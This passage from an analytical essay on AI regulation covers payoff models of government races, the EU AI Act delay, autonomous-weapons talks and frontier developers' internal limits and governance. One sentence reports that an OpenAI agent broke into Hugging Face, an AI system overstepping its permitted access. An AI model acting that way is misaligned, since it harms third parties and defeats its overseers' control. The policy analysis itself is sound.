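Export rules appeal to a government that wants to beat a rival, but a safety law can look like a handicap because it slows domestic developers without slowing foreign ones. The government then has a reason to repeal, postpone or barely enforce the law. If it does, developers no longer need to move, withhold a product or find an exemption to avoid it.

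### How governments and companies respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. Within one country it has four steps:

1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, companies comply or evade.
3. If they evade, the government tolerates this or extends its reach, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
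4. Companies can respond by leaving the market.

Companies are more likely to comply when evasion would cost them more, or when they fear tougher rules later. Evasion persists where a government lacks the technical skill or the political will to close loopholes. A law can reach beyond a government's borders, as the EU AI Act does by covering output produced abroad. A company can also leave a country, as Google did when it left China over censorship.

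A government might also never regulate because it sees little harm, because enforcement costs too much, or because its officials come to serve an industry's interests over the public's (regulatory capture). Lancieri and colleagues think technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, and that the French developer Mistral partly did the same in the EU.

Governments also compete with each other for AI companies and investment, and companies play them off against one another. The model has four possible global outcomes:

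| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Compliance is fairly cheap, scale matters little, and governments tolerate some evasion | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the US |
| Harmonisation | Differences between laws cost so much that governments agree to reduce them | Merger review |
| The Brussels effect | A large market regulates early and strictly, separate versions cost too much, and other powers don't push back hard | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers |
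| Fragmentation | Governments value control over AI more than the economies of scale they lose | China's controls on training data and foreign AI |

Lancieri (2025) writes in *AI regulation* that companies can exploit differences between countries' laws, but a government that shuts out foreign products to prevent this ends up with a smaller, more isolated market. Countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules.

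Lancieri and two colleagues expected fragmentation, with some cooperation where it is beneficial. They saw President Trump's January 2025 order, which rescinded several of President Biden's safety measures, as a push towards fragmentation. So far they look only partly right. CSIS compared nine regulatory frameworks for frontier AI, including US state bills and the EU's code of practice, and found that all of them require developers to have a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce risks. But the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror what the industry already does. Lancieri and colleagues had warned that the real danger was harmonisation on the companies' terms. A duty to publish a safety framework is better than nothing, but companies can easily accept it.

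### A payoff table for two governments

Suppose governments A and B each have a strict safety law and must decide whether to keep it or loosen it. A government that loosens alone gains a lead worth 4 to it, and its rival loses 4. Each government that loosens also causes 1 in expected harm to both countries, since an accident or a stolen model can cross borders. The numbers are invented, and A's payoff comes first.

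| | B keeps its law | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its law** | 0, 0 | –5, 3 |
| **A loosens** | 3, –5 | –2, –2 |

Government A does better by loosening its law whatever government B does. If B keeps its law, A gets 3 by loosening and 0 by keeping its own. If B loosens, A gets –2 by loosening and –5 by keeping. The same is true for B, so both loosen and get –2, although both would have got 0 if they had kept their laws. Competing developers face the same prisoner's dilemma.

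Each government's best choice is to loosen its rules whenever the value of the lead at stake exceeds the harm that loosening does to its own country. Neither government counts the harm to the other country, so each loosens more than would be good for the two together.

Both numbers depend on the particular rule. If a duty to publish a safety framework loses a country 0.2 in lead and prevents 0.5 in harm at home, repealing it makes no sense even in a race. A rule that delays every new model by six months is much more vulnerable to repeal. The history of US state bills roughly fits this. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding bill, in 2024 after strong industry opposition. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Legislators also removed mandatory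 outside evaluations from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though Illinois kept them. Industry lobbying could have produced the same pattern without any foreign rival, so this is only weak support for the model.

If governments expect much greater harm, the result changes in a way that depends on what causes the harm. The table below gives A's payoff under three assumptions.

| | Each loosening causes harm of 1 | Each loosening causes harm of 5 | Harm of 10 if anyone loosens |
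|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their laws | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A loosens | 3 | –1 | –6 |
| Only B loosens | –5 | –9 | –14 |
| Both loosen | –2 | –10 | –10 |

If each loosening causes harm of 5, A does better to keep its law, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so the race gives neither side a reason to loosen.

The last column describes a danger that one careless country can cause alone, such as a developer losing control of a very capable model. A wants to keep its law if B does, but if B loosens, A faces the harm anyway and would rather not fall behind as well. Two governments that both fear the same catastrophe can therefore still race towards it if neither trusts the other. With these figures, A should keep its law if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that B will do the same.

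Verification solves the problem in that last case, because A wants to match whatever B does. In the original table, A gains 3 by loosening even if it is certain that B won't. Verification helps there only if the two governments expect to deal with each other for years and each keeps its law only as long as the other does. A government that cheats gains 3 a year until its rival finds out, then loses 2 a year once both have loosened. If detection takes one year, two years of retaliation more than cancel the gain. If it takes three years, retaliation has to last five. If a three-year lead decides the race permanently, retaliation comes too late to matter.

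A government's restraint is easier for a rival to believe when only the legislature can lift the duties on AI developers. The rival can see a legislature repeal a statute, but it can't see an official quietly enforcing the law leniently or a military contract that removes a model's limits.

### Whether deregulation buys security

Governments act on what they believe about *D* and *h*, and Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that they have both wrong. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a state should drop restraints on its developers to outrun its adversaries, and write the rules later from a position of strength. This makes strategic sense only if three assumptions hold:

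1. The lead lasts. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
2. Regulation slows developers down a lot. Abiri cites research on environmental rules, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness and some evidence that such rules encourage cleaner technology.
3. Going faster without safeguards makes the country safer overall. Abiri thinks it does the reverse, first by making cyberattacks and disinformation easier, later by putting biological weapons within reach of small groups, and eventually by pushing states to deploy systems they can't control.

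The evidence on the first point is good but limited. A country that gives up safety rules for a lead of a few months makes a poor trade if the lead is worth little. But the lead could be worth a great deal if models do much of the work of building their successors, because the leader might then pull further ahead. Benchmarks of released models also don't measure the models that developers keep internal.

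Abiri's second reply is the least convincing. A limit on exhaust fumes leads engineers to build a cleaner car, but a rule that requires months of testing may only delay a model. Abiri also argues that investment flows towards regulated markets. The United States attracts far more private AI investment than the EU, which doesn't support that claim, though regulation is only one of many possible reasons for the gap.

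The third reply is the most important, and it is convincing for dangers that cross borders. If an unregulated American developer has poor security and a hostile state steals its model, the United States has helped arm its rival. But Abiri makes the opposing view rather easy to rebut by describing it as a belief that each extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk. Most people who want America to lead don't go that far.

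### A lead as a safeguard

The opposing view is that a lead in AI protects people if the right country holds it. Abiri quotes several proponents. Dario Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that AI would pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to American security within two to three years, but that pausing American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI said it wanted "American-led AI" to prevail over authoritarian AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. Google wrote that "democracies should lead".

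The reasoning behind this is respectable. If somebody is going to build very powerful AI, a state with elections, courts and a free press is less likely to abuse it. A country that is well ahead also has time to stop and test at the most dangerous point, which it wouldn't have in a close race. On this view, the loss from falling behind is far greater than the 4 in the payoff table, which strengthens the case for loosening the rules.

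But a lead protects people only if its holder uses some of it to work on safety, and a government that has repealed its safety rules has given up its main tool for making developers do that. A government can also gain a lead without loosening those rules, for example by denying a rival advanced chips. Amodei himself now calls for legislation as well as a lead.

Each side can also believe that it is the responsible one. Abiri quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, who told the Security Council in 2023 that "a certain developed country" was seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' development. If Washington and Beijing each think their own lead keeps the world safe, both will race. The argument for keeping a lead is a fairly good reason for export controls, but it doesn't justify repealing safety duties nearly as well.

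### National security as a lobbying argument

Developers have used the race to oppose particular laws. According to Abiri, OpenAI warned in its 2025 submission that state AI rules could hinder American competitiveness and "undermine" national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models, partly on national-security grounds. Anthropic warned that American developers might have to move overseas because of energy supply rather than safety rules.

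The argument that regulating domestic companies helps foreign rivals is older than the current AI race. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. An argument that can be used equally well against antitrust law and AI safety law deserves some suspicion. It could still be right in a given case, but officials can't easily check, because they depend on the developer to tell them how much a rule would slow it down.

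Companies would resist regulation even without a foreign rival. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes Amodei's 2024 response to SB 1047, which gave the "nascency" of AI evaluation as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. That argument has nothing to do with China. The race mostly makes officials more willing to listen to companies' objections.

The US federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. According to CSIS, the 2025 AI Action Plan recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules. An executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. Congress had already considered and dropped a ten-year ban on such laws, and states have kept legislating.

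A government in a race tends to loosen rules that protect the public from its own developers and to tighten rules that keep capabilities away from its rivals. The federal government's position shifted after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able in April 2026 to find thousands of software flaws by itself. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order under which future models with major security implications would have to be "proven safe" before release. The order that followed in June was voluntary, but the export controls on Mythos and Fable that month were mandatory.

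### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. These amendments can look at first like loosening under pressure.

The official reason for the delay is that the EU wasn't ready. Companies were supposed to have harmonised standards to follow, which are technical documents that explain how to meet the law's requirements. A company that follows one is presumed to comply. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Many member states were also late in setting up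 enforcement authorities. Without the delay, a small firm selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to guess what the law required, and might have had no regulator to ask.

Competitive pressure was also strong. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in an open letter published through the EU AI Champions Initiative. They complained that standards weren't ready and that complex rules stopped industry from using AI "at the scale required by global competition". ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* reported that the Commission refused, but by November, according to Euronews (2025), the Commission was proposing a delay itself.

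The United States also pressed the EU to loosen its rules. Verdict, a trade publication, cites reports that the US Mission to the EU lobbied against the code of practice for AI models, and notes that President Trump threatened tariffs over European digital rules. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes American pressure on those rules turning from rhetoric into explicit trade threats. The digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up by more than a third in two years, according to figures that the Polish institute PISM cites. In an analysis included in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026), campaigners matched the Commission's proposals with the lobbying positions of large technology companies. A match doesn't prove influence, since officials may have wanted the same things for their own reasons.

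The EU's choice of which rules to delay is better evidence of its motive. The company heads had also asked it to delay the duties for general-purpose models, but it refused, and both those duties and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule. If the EU had mainly feared losing the AI race, the rules on frontier models would have been the obvious ones to postpone. Instead, it postponed the rules for which its own preparations were late.

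Late standards aren't a complete explanation either. General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked for any. It relied on a code of practice instead, and could perhaps have produced something similar for high-risk systems. The amendments also made changes that have little to do with standards. For example, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, only to take measures to support that understanding. The late standards probably made some delay hard to avoid, and the competitive mood made legislators more willing to vote for it. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

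Critics disagree about whether the EU loosened its rules too much or too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU only gave itself more time. PISM, in *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, objects that the Commission skipped a full impact assessment and that the changes benefit large American companies rather than European competitiveness. If PISM is right, the payoff table doesn't describe the EU well, because a government gains no lead by loosening rules for its rival's companies. Trade threats would then explain the changes better than the race does. The postponement changed little for frontier developers, since the duties on their most powerful models stayed in place.

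### China, the summit talks and autonomous weapons

China has also adjusted its rules with the race in mind. Abiri describes how China's 2023 measures on generative AI dropped a draft requirement for licences before release, but kept security assessments, registration of algorithms and a duty to uphold "core socialist values". The Chinese government has its own reasons for wanting to control what chatbots tell people, whatever the United States does, so it benefits from some strict rules.

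On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. This counts against the idea that a race only ever loosens rules. But it is still a plan, and the eventual law would show restraint in the race with the United States only if it slowed down China's most capable models.

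Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Both leaders apparently see some shared danger, and in the payoff table that is when they have a reason to hold back. But neither described any way to check what the other does, so each still has to guess and can keep citing the other as a reason to loosen rules.

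Autonomous weapons are the hardest test because they are the use of AI in which a military lead matters most directly. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on these weapons. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) took the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a treaty negotiated within a year.

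UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended without a binding treaty. The conference told states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. That account blames Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames opposition from both Russia and the United States. The parties agreed to keep talking, a result that Ziegler (2026) called minimal in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

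The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states favoured a binding agreement, but those with the technology were reluctant. A country with no autonomous weapons programme gives up almost nothing by voting to ban such weapons, so the 163 votes are weak evidence of what states would do if they had a lead of their own. The convention also works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a rule, including those with the most to lose from it.

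## Law and internal structure under the same pressure

Until states agree on binding rules for military AI, the main limits on much of that work are the ones developers set for themselves. Developers' own limits are also the main ones on many models they never release. But these limits come under pressure from the same rivals, and sometimes the same government customers, that lead states to loosen their laws.

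### The four questions applied to both

The four questions about whether a legal duty binds a developer also work for a promise the developer makes on its own.

| | Law | Internal structure | Which usually binds harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it apply? | Only within its scope, which may leave out military work, unreleased models and other countries | To anything the company does, anywhere, if its leaders choose | Internal structure |
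| Can anyone detect a breach? | Regulators rely heavily on company reports, but can demand documents and punish false answers | Staff and directors can see inside the company, but may have reasons to stay quiet | Neither |
| Does a breach cost more than it gains? | Often not if the only penalty is a fine; usually yes if officials can block sales or prosecute | Staff and customers may leave, but few outsiders can sue | Law |
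| Who can waive it? | The legislature in public, or officials quietly | The people who made it, sometimes only with the consent of a board or trust | Law, unless the state itself wants the result |

A developer could decide tomorrow that none of its models will choose targets for a weapon. The rule would cover secret contracts, unreleased models and customers in countries with no AI law, and no legislature can act that widely or that fast. But the people who made the rule could drop it a week later, while a company that dislikes a statute has to comply, lobby or find a way out of its scope.

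A developer's employees often know about a breach long before a regulator does, but not when the customer is an army running the model on a classified network.

### Limits that companies loosened

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned the use of its products for "military and warfare". The company then rewrote them as a shorter set of principles, which kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people but dropped the general ban on military use. OpenAI said that some national-security work fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency secure open-source software. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defence against drones, and in June 2025 it received its Pentagon award.

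Google published AI principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. The revised principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In the post announcing them, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika referred to a global competition for AI leadership.

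Neither company needed outside permission to change its page. The new wording still sets some limits, but it is much harder to breach. A contract to pick out human targets from drone footage would probably have violated Google's old list. Now the company only has to decide that the oversight is adequate.

A company can also have good reasons for dropping a limit. OpenAI's old ban would have stopped it from helping an army secure its payroll, work that few people would object to. Both companies changed their policies before the Pentagon began demanding any-lawful-use clauses, so they were responding to the prospect of business, or had changed their minds, rather than giving in to a threat.

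Safety policies have changed too. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in the February 2026 version, reasoning that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

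Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals posing much of the risk anyway, the board and the company's trust must both explicitly approve the report, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). A veto makes sense here because competition will produce that excuse more reliably than any other. However, the veto is part of a company policy that Anthropic has already shown it will rewrite.

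### Limits that held, and what they cost

Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans is the clearest case of a developer keeping an internal limit despite the financial cost. The company estimated that the government's measures against it could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. By then it had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions on military customers, so the case shows only that it would defend a few restrictions under pressure.

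In the second, more recent case, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key passage. The delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, and is meant mainly to give the company time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

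Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. OpenAI also paused training in the summer of 2026, but only after its agent had broken into Hugging Face. Axios reported that Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

Anthropic's delay also went further than its securities filing suggested. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October filing, concluded that the company would admit outside evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic had slowed down at least a little on its own.

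The cost of the delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 offering price the week before, and they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Investors did not panic, but one morning's share price is weak evidence, especially since the essay making the announcement also contained other news.

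Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, against commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. On those figures, the company could also easily afford a six-week pause, though it might not be able to afford a two-year one. Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, since a company probably won't use a safeguard that would cause a financial crisis.

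The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7% of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports this estimate and adds that the model probably understates the effect slightly. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can keep finding better training methods in December and use them in January.

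Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build later ones, a measure that looks smaller but may matter more. Anthropic wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect of both waits, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

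| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The waits have a bigger effect than the pretraining delay because they recur with every new model. The effect is still modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The two sets of estimates roughly agree, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so any mistakes in it would affect both. They also assume that developers keep the waits in place throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, whereas Anthropic has called its 14-day wait an experiment.

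The estimate of two to three days measures only lost time. If Anthropic used the six weeks to stop a hostile state from stealing its next model, the delay was worth far more than the estimate implies, but outsiders can't yet tell whether it did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint to Fortune (2026) about temporary slowdowns earlier in the year, saying that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

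Amodei's delay was ad hoc in this sense. No rule required it, and if Anthropic had restarted after three weeks, nobody outside could have objected that it had broken a commitment.

### What Anthropic's trust and founders can block

Anthropic's governance structure is supposed to make such decisions less dependent on one person. It divides power between a trust and the company's seven co-founders and leaves public shareholders with very little control.

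Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders hold a single Class F share through a company they own together. According to Anthropic's filing, this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Neither share pays its holder anything.

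| Decision | The trust | The founders' share |
|---|---|---|
| Electing four of the seven directors | Decides, with extra approvals for one seat | No vote |
| Electing the other three | No vote | Decides |
| General shareholder proposals | No vote | Can pass or defeat them |
| Releasing a model | No direct say, apart from approving certain risk reports | No direct say |
| Obeying a government order | Cannot block it | Cannot block it |

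The structure is strongest against investors. If a large fund wanted Anthropic to release a model early to improve a bad quarter's results, it could buy every share on the market and still have only 49.9% of the general vote and no say over most of the board. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute the founders' share of the vote either, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

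The trust is much weaker against the company's own managers. Under the filing, it has no role in daily management or in setting strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). If Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, they would mainly have to act through the directors they choose, who could overrule or replace him. OpenAI's board tried something close to this in November 2023, but the threat of mass resignations defeated the attempt within days. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), law professor Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that a decision on a risky release go to the board.

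The trust's majority also depends on its seats being filled. In early October, one of its four board seats was empty, so its directors held three of six votes. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force.

It is less clear whether the founders could override the trust. Before the share offering, the charter gave shareholders no way to do so, and the trust's share could not be converted into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. Mowshowitz reads the new arrangement as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees have their own class of shares, which carries votes only on certain protections. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can be confident of resisting outside investors but not founders and employees acting together, as they may well do in a race.

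Few outsiders can enforce the trust's rules in court. According to Sharma, shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they together hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report reprinted by KSL, a 10% stake could cost up to $150 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but they are the parties most likely to have agreed to a breach.

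The trust's share of control has no expiry date, but the founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The board then splits into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms. This would slow down a hostile buyer, who could replace only about a third of the board each year.

None of this would have helped Anthropic when the Commerce Department cut off Fable and Mythos in June 2026, because a share structure can stop an investor from overruling the company but cannot protect it from the state.

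### Whether a rival simply takes the refuser's place

The usual objection to self-restraint is that it changes only which developer does the work. If Anthropic won't help with surveillance, another developer will, and the people under surveillance gain nothing.

Suppose a use would cause harm *h* with the refusing company's model. Let *p* be the chance that a rival takes the job, and *q* the harm its model would do as a share of *h*. Refusing then prevents harm of *h*(1 − *pq*). If a rival is 90% likely to step in and its model is 80% as harmful, perhaps because it is less capable, refusing prevents 28% of the harm. If the rival's weaker safeguards make it 20% more harmful, *pq* is 1.08 and refusing makes things 8% worse. (These figures are invented.)

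In the Pentagon dispute *p* was clearly high, since OpenAI announced an agreement within hours. The best reply is that a public refusal can lower *q*. Altman felt the need to say that OpenAI's agreement reflected limits much like Anthropic's. Anthropic's refusal may have improved the terms of the replacement agreement if those terms restrict anything, but it changed very little if they only repeat existing law, as they may.

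Amodei thinks rivals often copy good practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become interested in it "almost without fail". He is describing his own company's success, and a practice that helps with hiring is probably cheaper to copy than one that loses a defence contract. He also concedes that while the leading company has the most influence on others, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

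Anthropic itself applies the replacement argument to a pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI down, but thought a pause would hold only if the leading developers joined and could prove it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who has written about algorithms and society, told the magazine that the proposal wasn't "a genuine call to slow down".

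A company can consistently reject the argument when it is applied to surveillance and accept it when it is applied to pauses. A pause is meant to slow the whole frontier, which one company can barely do alone. But a company may refuse to spy on people simply because it wants no part in it. That reason holds whatever a rival does next, though the refusal protects the company's conscience more than it protects the public.

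A law lowers *p* for every rival it covers at once, which one company can't do. Partly for this reason, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules, even though the group ultimately wants an international agreement. The usual objection is that foreign developers would remain free, which brings back the race between governments. This objection is strong against general rules on training but very weak against a ban on using AI to watch Americans, because the Pentagon won't hire a Chinese developer to do that. When the only possible buyer is the legislature's own government, a domestic law can stop replacement almost completely.

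### When the state is the customer

A second, opposing argument is that when the state wants the dangerous use, law may restrain it no better than the company would, because the state writes the law. EU governments exempted their armies and intelligence services from the AI Act. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons, and in June 2026 the commerce secretary imposed and lifted controls on two models within 18 days. If a supplier can refuse, the state is at least not the only party deciding whether the use goes ahead.

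The state is not a single actor. Anthropic got most of the government's measures against it overturned in California because a judge could apply free-speech and due-process rules that the defence secretary had no power to waive. The company's internal limit survived partly because the law protected its right to have one. Without those rules, the threat to cut it off from every defence contractor's business might have made the company sign.

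The stronger version of the argument relies on the other court, the D.C. Circuit, which let the Pentagon treat a supplier's openly stated restrictions as a security risk. Judges often defer to the executive in wartime. Much of the work is also secret, so a court may never hear of a violation. These problems are serious, but they also affect a company's own limits. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts either, and it had less leverage than a court has.

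Companies also abandoned internal limits more easily than the argument assumes. OpenAI and Google dropped theirs before any official had threatened them. Unlike a judge with life tenure, a company that hopes to win defence work has a reason to please the customer. The argument therefore works against rules that the department using the AI can waive or interpret for itself, but much less well against a statute that gives a court or another independent body the final decision.

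Neither law nor a developer's internal structure can stop a government from using AI for mass surveillance if it has broad public support, passes a law to permit it and wins in court. The developer can only decline to take part. Anyone who wants it to have the power to prevent this has to explain why its executives rather than elected officials should hold that power.

### Making a company's promises enforceable

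Legal and internal restraints have different weaknesses, which suggests combining them. A developer knows its own systems well enough to write detailed rules, and a state can penalize the developer for breaking them.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If a developer's framework promises outside testing before extensive internal use and managers skip the test to catch up with a rival, the state's attorney general can sue, whereas without the statute the company would risk only embarrassment.

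SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue. The lawsuit and the publicity would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general is narrower but more forceful. It gives the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The company can't quietly remove this power because it has promised the state to keep it. Ordinarily, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses the risks, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release the model.

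The committee still has to be willing to act. Many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has reduced the overlap somewhat. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the nonprofit's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

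Even laws unrelated to AI can strengthen a developer's internal structure. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described Anthropic's trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement with its application to sell shares. US securities law also makes companies liable for material misstatements in such filings. This liability gives Anthropic a legal reason to describe its safeguards accurately, but doesn't oblige it to keep them.

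The best objection to enforceable promises is that companies will promise less. If a vague framework is legally safe and a precise one could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers will recommend the vague one. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. The timing fits the objection but doesn't prove it, since Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and that pressure existed regardless of the law.

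Legislators can answer the objection by setting a minimum that every framework must contain. Amodei's proposals for federal law would do much of this by requiring risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and roughly employee-level access for evaluators. They would also let the government block a release or an internal deployment after a defined administrative process. Lifland supports all of these measures but expects that officials would often have to make contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. A company might reasonably fear such calls from an administration that dislikes it, so the administrative process matters as much as the power to block.

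A legal minimum would also give the more careful companies some protection from their rivals. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require, presumably because waiting longer would put it behind rivals that did not. Similarly, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government to prepare ways for companies to slow down together, but did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

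Combining law and internal structure doesn't close the gap for military uses. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a developer that wrote a ban on autonomous weapons into its framework could still sign a contract that overrides the ban. To make the ban binding, Congress would have to restrict the military, or at least stop it from penalising suppliers that keep such limits.
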